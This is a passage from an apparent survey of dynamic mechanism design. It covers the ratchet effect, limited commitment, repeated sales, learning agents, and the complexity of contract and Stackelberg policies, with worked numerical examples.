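The same idea works in auctions. If two bidders draw new values between 0 and 1 in each round and there is no reserve, each gains 1/6 a round on average and the seller earns 1/3. The seller can raise its revenue to almost 2/3, the whole surplus, by charging each bidder almost 1/6 before the round. Kanoria and Nazerzadeh show that a seller who does not know the distribution can estimate each bidder's fee from the other bidders' bids. Bidders may then bid too high so that their rivals face high fees and stay away. The seller removes this incentive by simulating the bids of anyone who does not pay.

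Up-front fees work only if agents can pay in advance and bear the risk. About half the time, the buyer who pays almost 5 for ten goods will find that they are worth less to her than she paid.

Péter Eső and Balázs Szentes in 2007, and Alessandro Pavan, Ilya Segal and Juuso Toikka in 2014, developed the theory for preferences that change only partly. Under suitable conditions, the agent's rent comes from what it knew when it signed the contract, and the principal pays nothing on average for information that the agent receives later. But early information can also help the agent predict its later preferences. Suppose the buyer's value in each round is $\rho$ times her previous value plus a random change. If her first value is 1 dollar higher, her value in round $t$ is on average $\rho^{t-1}$ dollars higher. If she buys in all $T$ rounds, her rent is therefore higher by

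$$1 + \rho + \rho^2 + \dots + \rho^{T-1}.$$

With $\rho = 0$, this is 1 dollar. With $\rho = 0.9$, it stays below 10 dollars however long the contract lasts. If her value never changes, it is $T$ dollars, because what she knows at the start is worth as much to her in the last round as in the first.

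## When the principal cannot bind itself

A buyer who pays almost 5 dollars in advance for ten goods has to trust the seller to deliver them, and a patient who reveals a low cost has to trust the provider not to cut the next payment. Many principals cannot make such promises binding. Laffont and Tirole point out that a government cannot bind its successors, and that private contracts are costly to write and cannot cover every contingency. Such a principal can usually commit to its current contract but not to the terms of the next one.

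### Where the proof uses commitment

To turn a learning algorithm into a truthful mechanism, the principal must keep paying as if it had never heard the agent's report. In the three-action example, paying almost 7 a round for action 2 was the principal's best choice only while it believed the agent preferred action 1. After an honest report, the principal keeps paying that amount only because it has committed to do so.

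An agent who expects the payments to stop will not report honestly, so the simulation fails. Doval and Skreta (2022), in *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment*, trace the failure to how much the principal learns from a direct mechanism. The extra information does no harm if the principal can commit to ignoring it, but otherwise the principal will use whatever it learns, and the agent takes this into account when reporting.

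### Paying the future rent in advance

Suppose the health provider signs patients up for a trial week and then offers them a contract for ten more weeks. The provider honors each contract while it is in force, but during the trial week it cannot promise what the ten-week contract will pay. Neither the provider nor the patients discount the future.

The provider would like low-cost patients to choose seven days in the trial week and high-cost patients to choose four, so that it learns each patient's cost. In the ten-week contract, it would then offer low-cost patients 7 dollars a week for seven days and high-cost patients 8 dollars a week for four days, and neither group would gain anything.

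A low-cost patient who chooses four days in the trial week gains 4 dollars at once. The provider then mistakes the patient for a high-cost one, so the patient gains another 40 dollars over the next ten weeks. To make seven days equally attractive, the provider must pay 51 dollars in the trial week. This gives the patient a gain of 44 dollars, which includes all 40 dollars of the future rent, paid in advance.

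A high-cost patient would accept this offer too. Seven days of treatment cost that patient 14 dollars, which leaves a gain of 37. The provider then offers 7 dollars a week for seven days, and the patient turns this down and leaves. Because every patient chooses seven days under the first offer, the provider learns nothing about their costs from that choice.

Changing the payments for four and seven days cannot solve the problem. Let $D$ be how much more the provider pays for seven days than for four in the trial week, and let $W$ be the number of weeks in the later contract. Low-cost patients choose seven days only if $D \ge 3 + 4W$, and high-cost patients choose four only if $D \le 6$. Both conditions can hold only if $W$ is at most 3/4.

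The provider could also refuse to treat high-cost patients in the trial week, so that a low-cost patient who imitates them gains nothing until later. This raises the limit on $W$ to 7/4, still far below ten weeks. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983), in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, call such an offer a strongly selective scheme.

### The ratchet effect

Economists call the low-cost patient's behavior here the "ratchet effect". An agent that performs well today will face more demanding terms tomorrow, so it holds back. Freixas and colleagues study this effect in a centrally planned economy, where a planner rewards a firm for its output, learns from the result and then revises the reward. The firm's productivity is either high or low. In each of two periods, the planner offers a fixed sum plus a bonus for every unit produced.

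A highly productive firm can hide its productivity by producing only as much as an unproductive one would. This costs it some profit in the first period but brings it a rent in the second. If the lost profit is below the rent it would get if the planner learned nothing, the firm always hides. If the lost profit is above the rent it would get by fully convincing the planner it is unproductive, the firm always reveals itself. In between, it chooses randomly between hiding and revealing itself.

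The planner can make hiding more expensive by raising the first bonus, because the firm then loses more on every unit it holds back. If production costs rise with the square of output, doubling the bonus quadruples the cost of hiding. But the bonus may have to be very high to deter hiding. For a firm that is 25 per cent more productive than the alternative and has a discount factor of 0.9, the planner would need a bonus about 2.1 times the one it would choose if it knew the firm's productivity.

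With a continuum of types, no first-period scheme can get every agent to reveal its type. Laffont and Tirole prove this for a regulated firm that alone knows how efficient it is, and the argument also applies to patients. Suppose daily costs can be anything between 1 and 2 dollars, and each patient's choice in the trial week reveals the exact cost. The later contract, which buys $Q$ days of treatment in total, then leaves the patient no surplus.

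If the patient chooses the option meant for someone whose daily cost is higher by a small amount $\varepsilon$, the later contract will overpay by $\varepsilon$ for each day, a gain of $Q\varepsilon$. Let $g\varepsilon$ be the change in the patient's gain during the trial week.

1. The patient must not profit by exaggerating the cost, so $g + Q \le 0$.
2. The patient must not profit by choosing the option for a slightly lower cost and then leaving. That choice changes the trial-week gain by $-g\varepsilon$, so $g \ge 0$.

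The two conditions contradict each other. The patient can always walk away from the later contract, so understating the cost brings no later loss to offset the gain from overstating it.

A regulator may still learn roughly how efficient a firm is if firms in different efficiency ranges choose clearly different cost levels. Laffont and Tirole show that, when the cost of effort is quadratic, these levels must differ by at least the discount factor times the full cost reduction a fully informed regulator would want. So when the discount factor is near 1, the regulator can distinguish only very coarse groups. If the regulator is already fairly sure of the firm's efficiency, it does best among these simple schemes by setting the same cost target for all firms.

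Laffont and Tirole's evidence is anecdotal. A colleague told them of garment workers at Levi's who hid finished stock to avoid looking too productive. They also quote a 1978 account by Katz and Kahn of workers who expected management to cut piece rates for anyone earning much more than the standard. These cases fit the theory, but they do not show how common such behaviour is or how much it reduces output.

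### Selling to the same buyer without commitment

*Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics* (Hart and Tirole, 1987) studies a seller who deals repeatedly with a buyer whose value for the good never changes. Suppose that value is either 50 cents or 1 dollar, and three more rounds follow this one. A high-value buyer who accepts a price above 50 cents reveals her value and pays 1 dollar from then on. If refusing would convince the seller that her value is low, she would gain 50 cents in each later round. She would therefore accept now only if the seller paid her 50 cents to take the good, and a low-value buyer would accept that offer too.

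As the game nears its end, the buyer has less future rent to protect. *Perfect Bayesian Equilibria in Repeated Sales* (Devanur, Peres and Sivan, 2014) summarises results by Hart and Tirole for two possible values and by Klaus Schmidt for any finite list of values. In every equilibrium, the seller charges the lowest possible value in all but the last few rounds, and that number of final rounds does not grow with the length of the game.

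If the buyer's value is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, a seller who commits to the best fixed price earns 2,500 on average over 10,000 rounds. According to Devanur and colleagues, a seller who cannot commit earns a constant total, however many rounds there are. They then let the seller make one binding promise, never to raise the price after a purchase, and revenue over $n$ rounds rises to about $\sqrt{n/2}$, or 71 over 10,000 rounds. The promise makes accepting safer for the buyer, but she still has a reason to wait because the seller can lower the price after a refusal.

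The prediction is less clear when the game has no last round. *Repeated Sales with Multiple Strategic Buyers* (Immorlica, Lucier and colleagues, 2017) shows that almost any revenue is then possible in equilibrium with a single buyer. Only an equilibrium with zero revenue meets the paper's further criteria for a reasonable equilibrium.

*Repeated Sales with Heterogeneous Buyer Sophistication* (Patel, Pountourakis and Taggart, 2025) adds myopic buyers whom the seller cannot tell apart from forward-looking ones. This eliminates the equilibrium in which the seller gives everything away. In a natural family of other equilibria, the seller's revenue is within a constant factor of what it could earn with commitment, as long as the discount factor is bounded away from 1. This holds even if myopic buyers are extremely rare.

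However, Patel and colleagues find that over only two rounds, a few myopic buyers can reduce revenue further. A myopic buyer refuses a price only when it exceeds what the good is worth to her. Their presence makes a refusal stronger evidence of a low value, so forward-looking buyers refuse more often.

*Dynamic Pricing with Limited Commitment* (2021) finds that the ratchet effect removes the gains from changing prices over time for any degree of persistence in the buyer's values. The exceptions include goods that are substitutes and values that tend to move in opposite directions, since a high value today then gives the seller no reason to charge more tomorrow.

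### Telling the truth some of the time

A principal without commitment can still learn something if agents reveal their preferences only some of the time. Suppose 70 of every 100 patients have the low cost. With commitment, the provider would pay only for seven days, at 7 dollars a week, and average 77 dollars per patient over the eleven weeks. Without commitment, it could use the trial week to offer 8 dollars for four days and 11 dollars for seven.

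If all the low-cost patients chose seven days, a choice of four days would prove that a patient had the high cost. The provider would then offer 8 dollars a week for four days, and low-cost patients would regret revealing their cost. Suppose instead that 40 of the 70 low-cost patients choose seven days, and the other 30 choose four, as do the 30 high-cost patients. A patient who chose four days is then equally likely to have either cost, and the provider earns an average of 5 dollars a week per patient whether it offers both options or pays 7 dollars for seven days only. If it offers only seven days, low-cost patients gain 4 dollars in the trial week and nothing afterwards, whichever option they chose, so they are willing to split in this way.

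| What happens | Provider's average per patient over eleven weeks |
|---|---|
| The provider commits to paying only for seven days | 77.00 |
| Everyone takes four days in the trial week | 74.00 |
| 40 of the 70 low-cost patients reveal themselves | 74.80 |

The trial week works like a direct mechanism in which a low-cost patient reports the cost truthfully with probability 4/7. Bester and Strausz (2001), in *Contracting with Imperfect Commitment and the Revelation Principle*, prove that a principal facing a single agent can always use a mechanism of this kind. It asks only for the agent's type, and truthful reporting is one of the agent's best strategies, though the agent may not always choose it. Doval and Skreta note that the proof requires a finite number of types.

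The solution is fragile because low-cost patients have to split between the options in the right proportions, even though they have no preference between them. If too many reveal their low cost, the provider concludes that those who chose four days mostly have the high cost, and changes its offer.

### Showing the principal only a belief

Doval and Skreta restore truthful reporting by placing a device between the agent and the principal. The agent reports its type to the device, which hides the report and shows the principal only a belief, a probability for each type. The report affects the current action and payment only through that belief.

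In the example, the device always shows "50 per cent low-cost" after a high-cost report. After a low-cost report, it shows "100 per cent low-cost" with probability 4/7 and "50 per cent low-cost" otherwise. A patient gets 11 dollars for seven days if the device shows 100 per cent, and 8 dollars for four days if it shows 50 per cent. The provider gets the same information and the same 74.80 dollars as before, but every patient now reports honestly. The provider can make honesty strictly better for low-cost patients by adding a cent to the payment for seven days, while the device keeps the two messages in the right proportions.

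The beliefs have to be accurate. Here, the believed probability that a patient is low-cost is 100 per cent for 40 per cent of patients and 50 per cent for the other 60 per cent, so it averages 70 per cent, the true share of low-cost patients. Doval and Skreta prove that a principal who can commit only to the current mechanism can reproduce any equilibrium outcome with such a device and honest reports, if everyone can also observe a common random signal. The principal chooses how much to learn, but the beliefs must be accurate, the agent must be willing to take part and report honestly, and the principal must later respond to each belief in the way that is best for itself.

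The principal can also earn more with a device than with direct reports. Bester and Strausz (2003), in *Contracting with Imperfect Commitment and Noisy Communication*, give an example with two equally likely kinds of worker, one of whom finds fast work harder. The employer can commit to a wage for each message it may receive, but not to the speed of work, which it sets afterwards.

| | Worker reports directly | Worker reports to a device |
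|---|---|---|
| Chance that a slower worker leads to the "slow" message | 50% | 80% |
| Wage and speed after "slow" | 5.00 and 5.0 | 6.02 and 5.0 |
| Wage and speed after "fast" | 20.00 and 10.0 | 31.20 and 13.3 |
| Employer's average payoff | 27.50 | 28.70 |

A slower worker who reports directly will choose between the two messages at random only if both leave the worker equally well off. When the device sends the message instead, the slower worker gains about 1 from "slow" and loses about 4 from "fast". This worker would never choose "fast" directly, but accepts the lottery because the two outcomes average to zero. The employer can then make "fast" a more reliable message and ask for a higher speed after receiving it. This works only if the worker cannot quit after seeing the message.

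### Substitutes for commitment

A principal can publish its payment algorithm so that agents can check each payment against it. But the principal may later replace the algorithm and apply the new version to data already collected. Agents would need some assurance about the data as well as the code. Doval and Smolin point out that repeated use of a fixed algorithm may also disclose what the principal wants to hide, such as a lender's private view of credit conditions.

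A third party could also hold the data. It could operate the device that Doval and Skreta describe, or simply conceal each agent's identity. Liang, in a lecture note also called *Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics*, reports that a seller who supplies a new good each period and cannot recognise returning buyers earns as much without commitment as with it. A buyer's choice then cannot raise her own later price. Immorlica and colleagues find a similar benefit when a seller must charge several buyers the same price, because the seller can make less use of what any one buyer reveals.

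The third party must be honest, and it must control everything the principal could learn from. If the provider can see that a particular patient took the medicine every day for 11 dollars, hiding that patient's report does little to protect the patient. Concealing identities also prevents the provider from tailoring payments to individual patients, even when both sides would benefit.

Long contracts protect the agent if the two sides cannot agree to change them. Suppose the provider signs an eleven-week contract to pay only for seven days a week, at 7 dollars a week. High-cost patients refuse treatment in the first week. The provider and these patients would then both gain by agreeing on slightly more than 8 dollars for four days. Low-cost patients foresee this and refuse in the first week too. Liang reports that a seller whose long contract can be renegotiated earns more than one who can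 sign only short contracts, but less than one with full commitment.

Binding the agent may help more. If patients who took 51 dollars in the trial week had to stay for ten more weeks at 7 dollars a week, a high-cost patient would lose 33 dollars overall and choose four days instead, while low-cost patients would still accept. If two in five patients had the low cost, the provider would average 52.80 dollars per patient, the same as it would earn by committing to its best menu for all eleven weeks. A supplier might agree to such terms, but a provider can hardly force a patient to take medicine.

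A principal may also keep its word to protect its reputation. Suppose two in five patients have the low cost, and the provider has promised to keep paying 8 dollars for four days and 11 for seven. It earns 4.80 dollars a week per patient if it keeps that promise. Once patients have revealed their costs, it could cut the payments to low-cost patients and earn 6.40. If later patients heard about this and always chose four days, it would earn only 4 dollars a week from each of them. By cutting the payments, the provider would therefore gain 1.60 dollars for each week of treatment it sells to current patients and lose 80 cents for each week it sells to later ones. Protecting its reputation is worthwhile only if it expects to sell later patients at least twice as many weeks of treatment as current patients have left, and if later patients would find out about the cut.

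## Agents who are still learning, and actions the principal cannot see

So far, we have assumed that the agent knows its own utility vector and, usually, that the principal sees which action the agent took. Either assumption can fail. A patient who has never taken statins doesn't know how bad the side effects will be, and a provider without pill counts sees only test results, not whether the patient took the pills.

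### Error, exploration and pretence

Suppose the provider offers a new patient 9 dollars for seven days of treatment that would really cost the patient 7 dollars, and the patient refuses. The patient may overestimate the cost after a bad first week. The patient may think the offer is good but want to find out what a week without treatment is like. Or the patient may be holding out for more money. The provider sees the same refusal in all three cases.

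If the provider keeps making the offer, a patient who made an error or was exploring will probably accept it eventually. A patient who is pretending will keep refusing, but so will one who has learned that treatment costs more than 9 dollars. A patient can also imitate the early mistakes of someone who is still learning, so a longer record doesn't reliably show who is pretending.

Random errors do much less harm than deliberate ones. In *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design*, the principal sees the agent's action with random noise, and the agent can shift its action to mislead the principal. Let $C_T$ limit the expected sum of the squared shifts over $T$ rounds. The lowest regret that any learning rule can guarantee is then of order

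$$\max\{\log T,\ \min\{C_T, T\}\}.$$

Without shifts, regret grows only like $\log T$ because the noise averages out, but shifts that all go in the same direction don't average out. The proof compares two agents with slightly different preferences. The first can add a constant to its actions so that the principal observes exactly what it would observe from the second. The more accurately the principal learns the second agent's preferences, the more the first can gain by imitating it.

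### Estimates from an agent who makes mistakes

In *When the Agent Learns Too*, Dogan, Shen and Aswani (2023) study a principal who learns from an agent that is itself learning. In their main example, an electricity company pays a firm to reserve some of the storage in the many customers' batteries that the firm controls. The firm learns from experience how much profit it makes from each amount it reserves, and the electricity company never sees that profit.

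To allow for contradictory choices, the principal adds up, for each vector, how much the agent would have given up over past rounds if that vector were correct. It then chooses the vector with the smallest total.

For example, suppose the agent once refused a payment of 0.5 to switch from its favourite action to action 3, but twice accepted 0.3. If the true gap between the two actions is 0.3, only the refusal was a mistake, and it cost the agent 0.2. If the gap is 0.5, both acceptances were mistakes, and they cost the agent 0.4 in total. The principal therefore chooses 0.3 as its estimate of the gap.

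This method needs the agent's good choices to outweigh its mistakes. Dogan and colleagues assume that the probability of a mistake in round $t$ eventually falls at least as fast as $\sqrt{\log t/t}$, up to a constant. They prove that this holds for a simple learning agent that usually takes the action that looks best but picks one at random with a probability proportional to $1/\sqrt{t}$.

The principal has to experiment more often than the agent. With the paper's simulation settings, the agent would choose at random in about 3,900 of 40,000 rounds, and the principal would offer random payments in about 11,800.

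The regret bound is of order $T^{11/12}$, apart from a logarithmic factor and an arbitrarily small increase in the exponent. At that rate, the principal needs about 4,000 times as many rounds to halve its average loss. In the simulations, the estimates and payments moved closer to the correct values in longer games, but Dogan and colleagues ran each setting only five times.

### When the agent's preferences seem to move

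Liu and Ratliff (2025), in *Principal-Agent Bandit Games with Self-Interested and Exploratory Learning Agents*, object that the agent in this model still takes its truly best action whenever it isn't exploring, which a new learner could hardly do. In their own model, the agent takes the action whose average reward so far plus the offered payment is highest.

An ordinary binary search can fail against an agent who is still learning, because the target payment changes as the agent updates its reward estimates. If the agent has tried an action four times with an average reward of 0.5, and the fifth reward is 1, the average rises to 0.6. After 400 trials with the same average, a reward of 1 would raise it by only about 0.001.

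Liu and Ratliff therefore change the search in three ways. After a refusal, the principal offers the last accepted payment again. If the agent refuses that too, the required payment has moved out of range, so the principal ends the search. The principal then adds a margin to cover later changes in the agent's averages. It also keeps paying occasionally for actions it has already ruled out, so that the agent's averages for them stabilise. Otherwise, one unusually high reward from a rarely tried action could change which action the agent prefers and make the payments too low.

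The principal needs to compare the actions' combined value to both sides to decide which to rule out, but it cannot see the agent's averages, so it gets the agent to make the comparison. For each remaining action, the principal offers a payment equal to its own average benefit from that action plus 1, with a small bonus for the action it is testing. The agent then picks the action with the highest combined value, counting the bonus. If the agent passes over the tested action despite the bonus, the principal rules that action out.

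If the agent also explores, the principal cannot tell in which rounds, so it repeats each search about $\log T$ times to make it very likely that at least one contains no exploration. It tries the resulting payments from lowest to highest until one works reliably, and it rules out an action only if the agent passes it over in most of the repeated tests.

The table leaves out logarithmic factors and the effect of the number of actions.

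| How the agent chooses | Method | Order of regret |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes its truly best action | Binary search (IPA) | $\sqrt{T}$ |
| Usually takes its truly best action, sometimes explores | Dogan and colleagues | $T^{11/12}$ |
| Usually takes its truly best action, sometimes explores | Liu and Ratliff | $\sqrt{T}$ |
| Follows its own averages | Liu and Ratliff | $\sqrt{T}$ |
| Follows its own averages, sometimes explores | Liu and Ratliff | $T^{2/3}$ |
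| Follows its own estimates of the value of $d$ features | Liu and Ratliff | $d^{4/3}\,T^{2/3}$ |

These agents are all myopic rather than strategic, and the principal knows this. Dogan and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could learn its true rewards and then choose as if they were different, and that the principal could not prevent this.

Liu and Ratliff's test for ruling out actions would even help such an agent. The payments in the test reveal the principal's average benefit from each action, which the agent needs to know to choose the most profitable pretence.

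### Agents with long memories

Another approach assumes only that the agent has no regret, meaning that its average payoff eventually at least matches what it could have earned by always taking the same action. The agent can follow any learning rule that achieves this. In *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove that a principal can use payments to learn the utilities of any no-regret agents to any desired precision, in a number of rounds polynomial in the size of the game.

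A no-regret agent can make a mistake in any one round, but its total loss from mistakes is limited. Suppose its total regret over 10,000 identical offers is at most 100, and one action is better than every other by at least 0.05. Then it takes the other actions in at most 2,000 rounds, so the action it chooses most often is the best one. *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (2026) extends this to several agents. The principal pays all but one of them enough to keep them on fixed actions in most rounds, and searches for the payments that change the remaining agent's choice.

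A no-regret agent can still pretend to have different preferences for a short time. In the five-action experiment, the agent who imitated a value of 0.43 for action 3 would lose less than 5 in total from its false refusals, well within an allowed regret of 100. It could not refuse the same good offer in thousands of rounds and remain a no-regret agent. But a strategic agent would accept more regret if later payments made up for it.

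Some no-regret agents are slow to respond because they give old rounds as much weight as recent ones. In *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent*, Ananthakrishnan, Dagan and Yang (2025) study an agent who responds to the average of the principal's past actions. The principal influences the agent through its own actions, without payments, and does not know the agent's utility.

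To test a very different strategy, the principal must shift its average over all rounds. If it has played action B in a quarter of all rounds and wants to raise the share to three quarters, it must play B for twice as many rounds as the game has already lasted. Each such swing triples the length of the game, so ten swings make it about 59,000 times as long. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Brown and colleagues that even approximating the principal's best strategy can take a number of rounds exponential in the number of the agent's actions.

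They avoid this problem by aiming for a local equilibrium, a strategy that the principal cannot improve much with a small change. The principal moves the average a little at a time and watches for when the agent switches actions. Under certain conditions on the game, the number of rounds is polynomial in the number of actions but exponential in $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that the principal cannot avoid this exponential dependence on $1/\varepsilon$. A local equilibrium may also be much worse for the principal than the best strategy, though in security games the two are equally good.

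### Paying for results

A principal who can't see an agent's effort has to pay for results, because an agent promised money for great effort could make a moderate effort and claim the same payment.

In the earlier example from Dütting and colleagues, the principal's reward is either 7 or 1 if the agent makes an effort. Moderate effort costs the agent 1 and gives a 1/2 chance of the higher reward, while greater effort costs 2 and raises that chance to 5/6. Doing nothing costs the agent nothing and brings the principal no reward. The principal's best contract pays the agent 3 when the reward is 7 and nothing otherwise. After costs, the agent gets 0.5 on average from either level of effort, so a slightly higher payment makes greater effort the better choice. The principal keeps almost 3.5 on average.

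A visible choice reveals something definite about the agent's preferences, but an outcome is only weak evidence. If the principal thinks both levels of effort are equally likely and sees a reward of 7, the probability of greater effort rises only to 62.5 per cent. The principal would need about 30 rounds under the same contract to tell the two levels apart with a 2 per cent chance of error. Even this assumes the principal knows how likely each outcome is under each level of effort.

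The principal cannot learn about some actions in this way. Suppose a third level of effort costs 1.7 and brings 7 with probability 2/3. The agent could get the same results at an average cost of 1.5 by tossing a coin between moderate and greater effort. Under any contract, at least one of those two is therefore better for the agent than the third level, so the principal can never induce the third level and observe its results.

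Dütting and colleagues report regret bounds that Zhu and others proved in 2023 for a principal who starts without this knowledge. The principal meets a new agent in each of $S$ rounds, drawn from a fixed population, and offers a payment for each of $m$ outcomes. The agent responds only to the current contract. Apart from logarithmic factors, the principal can keep its regret to order $\sqrt{m}\,S^{1-1/(2m+1)}$, and no algorithm can do better than order $S^{1-1/(m+2)}$. If the principal uses only linear contracts, which pay the agent a fixed share of the reward, both bounds are order $S^{2/3}$.

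| Contracts | Order of regret | Increase in rounds needed to halve the average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Any contract, 3 outcomes | Between $S^{4/5}$ and $S^{6/7}$ | 32 to 128 times |
| Any contract, 10 outcomes | Between $S^{11/12}$ and $S^{20/21}$ | 4,096 to about 2 million times |
| Linear contracts | $S^{2/3}$ | 8 times |

Linear contracts are easier to learn than contracts with a separate payment for each outcome, because the principal can safely offer slightly too large a share. The agent then works at least as hard as before, and the principal loses only the extra share. When each outcome has its own payment, raising one payment may make the agent switch to an action much worse for the principal.

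The two regret bounds use different benchmarks, however. The regret of a principal limited to linear contracts is measured against the best linear contract, which earns it 3 a round in the example above instead of 3.5. Its regret doesn't include that 0.5 difference. In the worst case, the best contract of any kind earns $n$ times as much as the best linear one, where $n$ is the number of actions.

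The lower bound for general contracts holds even for a single agent who never changes, but the proof gives that agent a number of actions exponential in $m$. *Regret Minimization in Single-Dimensional Contract-Design with Binary Actions* (Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli, 2026) shows how much easier the problem is when the agent can only work or shirk. In its model, the principal knows how likely each outcome is under each action, and only the agent's cost of effort is hidden.

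Suppose a patient reaches a cholesterol target with probability 80 per cent on the medicine and 30 per cent without it. If the provider pays $p$ for reaching the target, taking the medicine raises the patient's expected payment by $0.5p$. The patient takes it if this increase is at least the patient's cost of taking it. With more outcomes there are many possible contracts, but each patient's choice still depends only on the difference in expected payment. The provider can therefore search for the right value of this one number and use the cheapest contract that produces it.

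Poiani and colleagues prove that the best possible regret is of order $T^{2/3}$ when the agents' costs vary arbitrarily from round to round, and of order $\sqrt{T}$, apart from logarithmic factors, for a single agent with a fixed cost. Neither bound depends on the number of outcomes. If the provider could see whether a patient with a fixed cost took the medicine, a binary search would find the right payment with regret of order $\log T$.

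### Mistaken beliefs about the world

When payments depend on outcomes, the agent's choice also depends on what it believes its actions will achieve. Suppose taking the medicine costs a patient 7 dollars. A well-informed patient would take it if promised 14 dollars for reaching the target. But this patient thinks the medicine raises the chance of reaching the target from 30 per cent to only 60 per cent, so they won't take it unless the promised payment is at least about 23 dollars.

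A well-informed patient for whom the medicine costs 11.67 dollars would respond to every such payment the same way, so the provider can't tell from these choices whether a patient has a mistaken belief or a higher cost. If the provider could check whether patients took the medicine and pay them directly for doing so, the first patient would accept just over 7 dollars and the second would not. The provider could also show both patients the evidence that the medicine works, which should change only the first patient's choices.

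*Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues, 2026) avoids this ambiguity by assuming that the principal knows the agent's costs, knows how the world works and sees every action. Only the agent's beliefs are hidden. The principal starts with a list of 300 possible sets of beliefs and uses Bayes' rule to give more weight to those that better explain the agent's actions. The results of those actions don't help the principal infer the agent's beliefs, because they depend only on how the world works.

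Yılmaz and colleagues do not prove a regret bound. In their simulations, the principal identified the agent's beliefs when it saw three decisions in a row in each of 200 episodes. When it saw only one decision per episode, it sometimes settled on the wrong estimate of those beliefs, because several sets of beliefs predicted the same actions in the situations that came up.

They also find that the principal promises more to an agent with mistaken beliefs but pays less. Suppose the agent thinks an outcome has a 10 per cent chance when the true chance is 1 per cent. A promise of 100 dollars for that outcome seems worth 10 dollars to the agent but costs the principal only 1 dollar on average. The agent's beliefs never change in these simulations, but a real agent might notice that the money rarely comes.

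### Truthfulness without a known utility

Under the definition of truthfulness used so far, an agent that doesn't know its own utility can be truthful only by luck. Dogan and colleagues instead call such an agent truthful if its choices fit its current estimates. But exploration is then untruthful, even when the agent explores only to find out what it likes.

A better test of truthfulness is whether the agent would make the same choices if those choices could not affect later payments. By this test, an agent that makes errors, explores or holds mistaken beliefs is still truthful, unless it is also trying to influence the principal. A fixed menu still makes truthful behaviour a best response. Under any other rule, the principal can't check from the record alone whether the agent is truthful, because it never sees what the agent would have chosen if later payments had not been at stake.

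The principal can also limit its questions to what the agent has already experienced. Kandasamy, Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *VCG Mechanism Design with Unknown Agent Values under Stochastic Bandit Feedback*, consider a computing service whose customers don't know in advance what each level of service is worth to them. After each round, every customer reports the benefit it received, and truthfulness means reporting that benefit correctly. Customers don't need to calculate averages because the mechanism does so from their reports.

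The mechanism alternates between free trials of every service level and longer periods in which it charges. In the charging periods, it chooses the allocation that seems to have the highest total value and charges each customer for the loss its presence causes the others. If the mechanism learns only from the trials, no customer can gain more than order $T^{2/3}$ from false reports over $T$ rounds, whatever the other customers do, so the gain per round shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows. The mechanism can choose better allocations by learning from every round, but the limit on the gain from lying then holds only if the other customers are truthful.

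These customers don't discount the future, yet they have little reason to lie. The mechanism is designed to maximize total value rather than revenue, and it calculates each customer's price from the other customers' reports. A customer who reports a large benefit may change the allocation, but doesn't reveal how much more the seller could charge.

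## Computing, funding and explaining the mechanism

A mechanism that is incentive compatible in theory can still be too hard to compute, too expensive to fund or too confusing for people to use well. Some of these obstacles are proved by theorems, while others are engineering problems or are observed in how people behave, so they need different remedies.

### Finding the best policy

In Gan and colleagues' work on the poacher, the leader counters pretence with a policy, a menu that assigns a strategy to each type of follower the leader may observe and specifies how that type should respond. The follower chooses a type to imitate, the leader plays the strategy for that type, and the follower has to respond as that type would.

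The poacher is equally likely to be type A or type B. The defender does best to patrol area 1 three quarters of the time against type A and half the time against type B. If type B responds by attacking area 1, type A gains by imitating it, and the defender averages 0. But the defender can patrol area 1 slightly more than half the time against type B, so that type B attacks area 2. This lowers the defender's payoff against type B from 0 to −0.005. To imitate type B, type A would now have to attack area 2, which would give it −1/3 rather than the 0 it gets by behaving truthfully. Both types therefore behave truthfully, and the defender averages about 0.25.

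The policy works only if the poacher has to keep behaving like the type it imitates. If type A could pass for type B and then attack area 1 anyway, it would still get a payoff of 1.

Finding the best policy is hard when there are many types, because a strategy that suits one type may tempt others to imitate that type. If followers never pretended, the leader could quickly find the best strategy for each type separately. Gan and colleagues show the difficulty with a graph in which each point is a type, and a line joins two types if the leader cannot profit from both. Finding the best policy then means finding the largest set of points with no lines between them, which is a well-known hard problem. Assuming that P ≠ NP, the standard conjecture that many such problems have no fast solution, they prove that with $k$ types no fast algorithm can guarantee the leader a share of the best possible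 payoff much larger than $1/k$, even if the follower has only three actions. The leader can secure a $1/k$ share by designing the policy for the single most profitable type.

The problem becomes easy if the leader can assign lotteries to types and requires truthful reports, because a linear programme can then find the best policy. Lotteries can also raise the leader's payoff. In one example with three equally likely types of poacher, the defender gets at most 1/3 without lotteries and 2/3 with them. If the leader doesn't require truthful reports, the problem remains hard even with lotteries. The problem is also easy if the number of types is small and fixed.

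The theorem concerns the worst case. In randomly generated games, Gan and colleagues found that a leader who ignored deception usually earned almost as much as they would have earned from honest followers.

Lotteries also help a principal who cannot see the agent's action. *Designing Menus of Contracts Efficiently* (Castiglioni, Marchesi and Gatti, 2022) studies a principal who offers a contract for each type of agent and bases payment on the outcome. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee any fixed share of what the best menu of ordinary contracts would earn, even with four possible outcomes. If each item on the menu can be a lottery over contracts, a fast algorithm can get as close to the best payoff as the principal likes.

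### Menus for several goods

When a single number describes the agent's preferences, the envelope formula gives the payments. No such formula is available when the preferences take several numbers to describe, as when a buyer has a separate value for each of several goods.

In an example from *The Complexity of Optimal Mechanism Design* (Daskalakis, Deckelbaum and Tzamos, 2012), a buyer values the first good at 1 or 2 and the second at 1 or 3, with all four combinations equally likely. The revenue-maximizing menu offers both goods for 4, or the first good plus a 50 per cent chance of the second for 2.50.

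| Value of first good | Value of second good | What the buyer takes | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | nothing | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | both goods | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | first good and the lottery | 2.50 |
| 2 | 3 | both goods | 4 |

If buyers settle ties in the seller's favour, the seller earns 2.625 on average, compared with at most 2.50 from selling the goods separately and 2.25 from selling them only as a bundle. The lottery attracts the buyer who cares mainly about the first good, but is just unattractive enough that the buyer with the highest values still pays 4.

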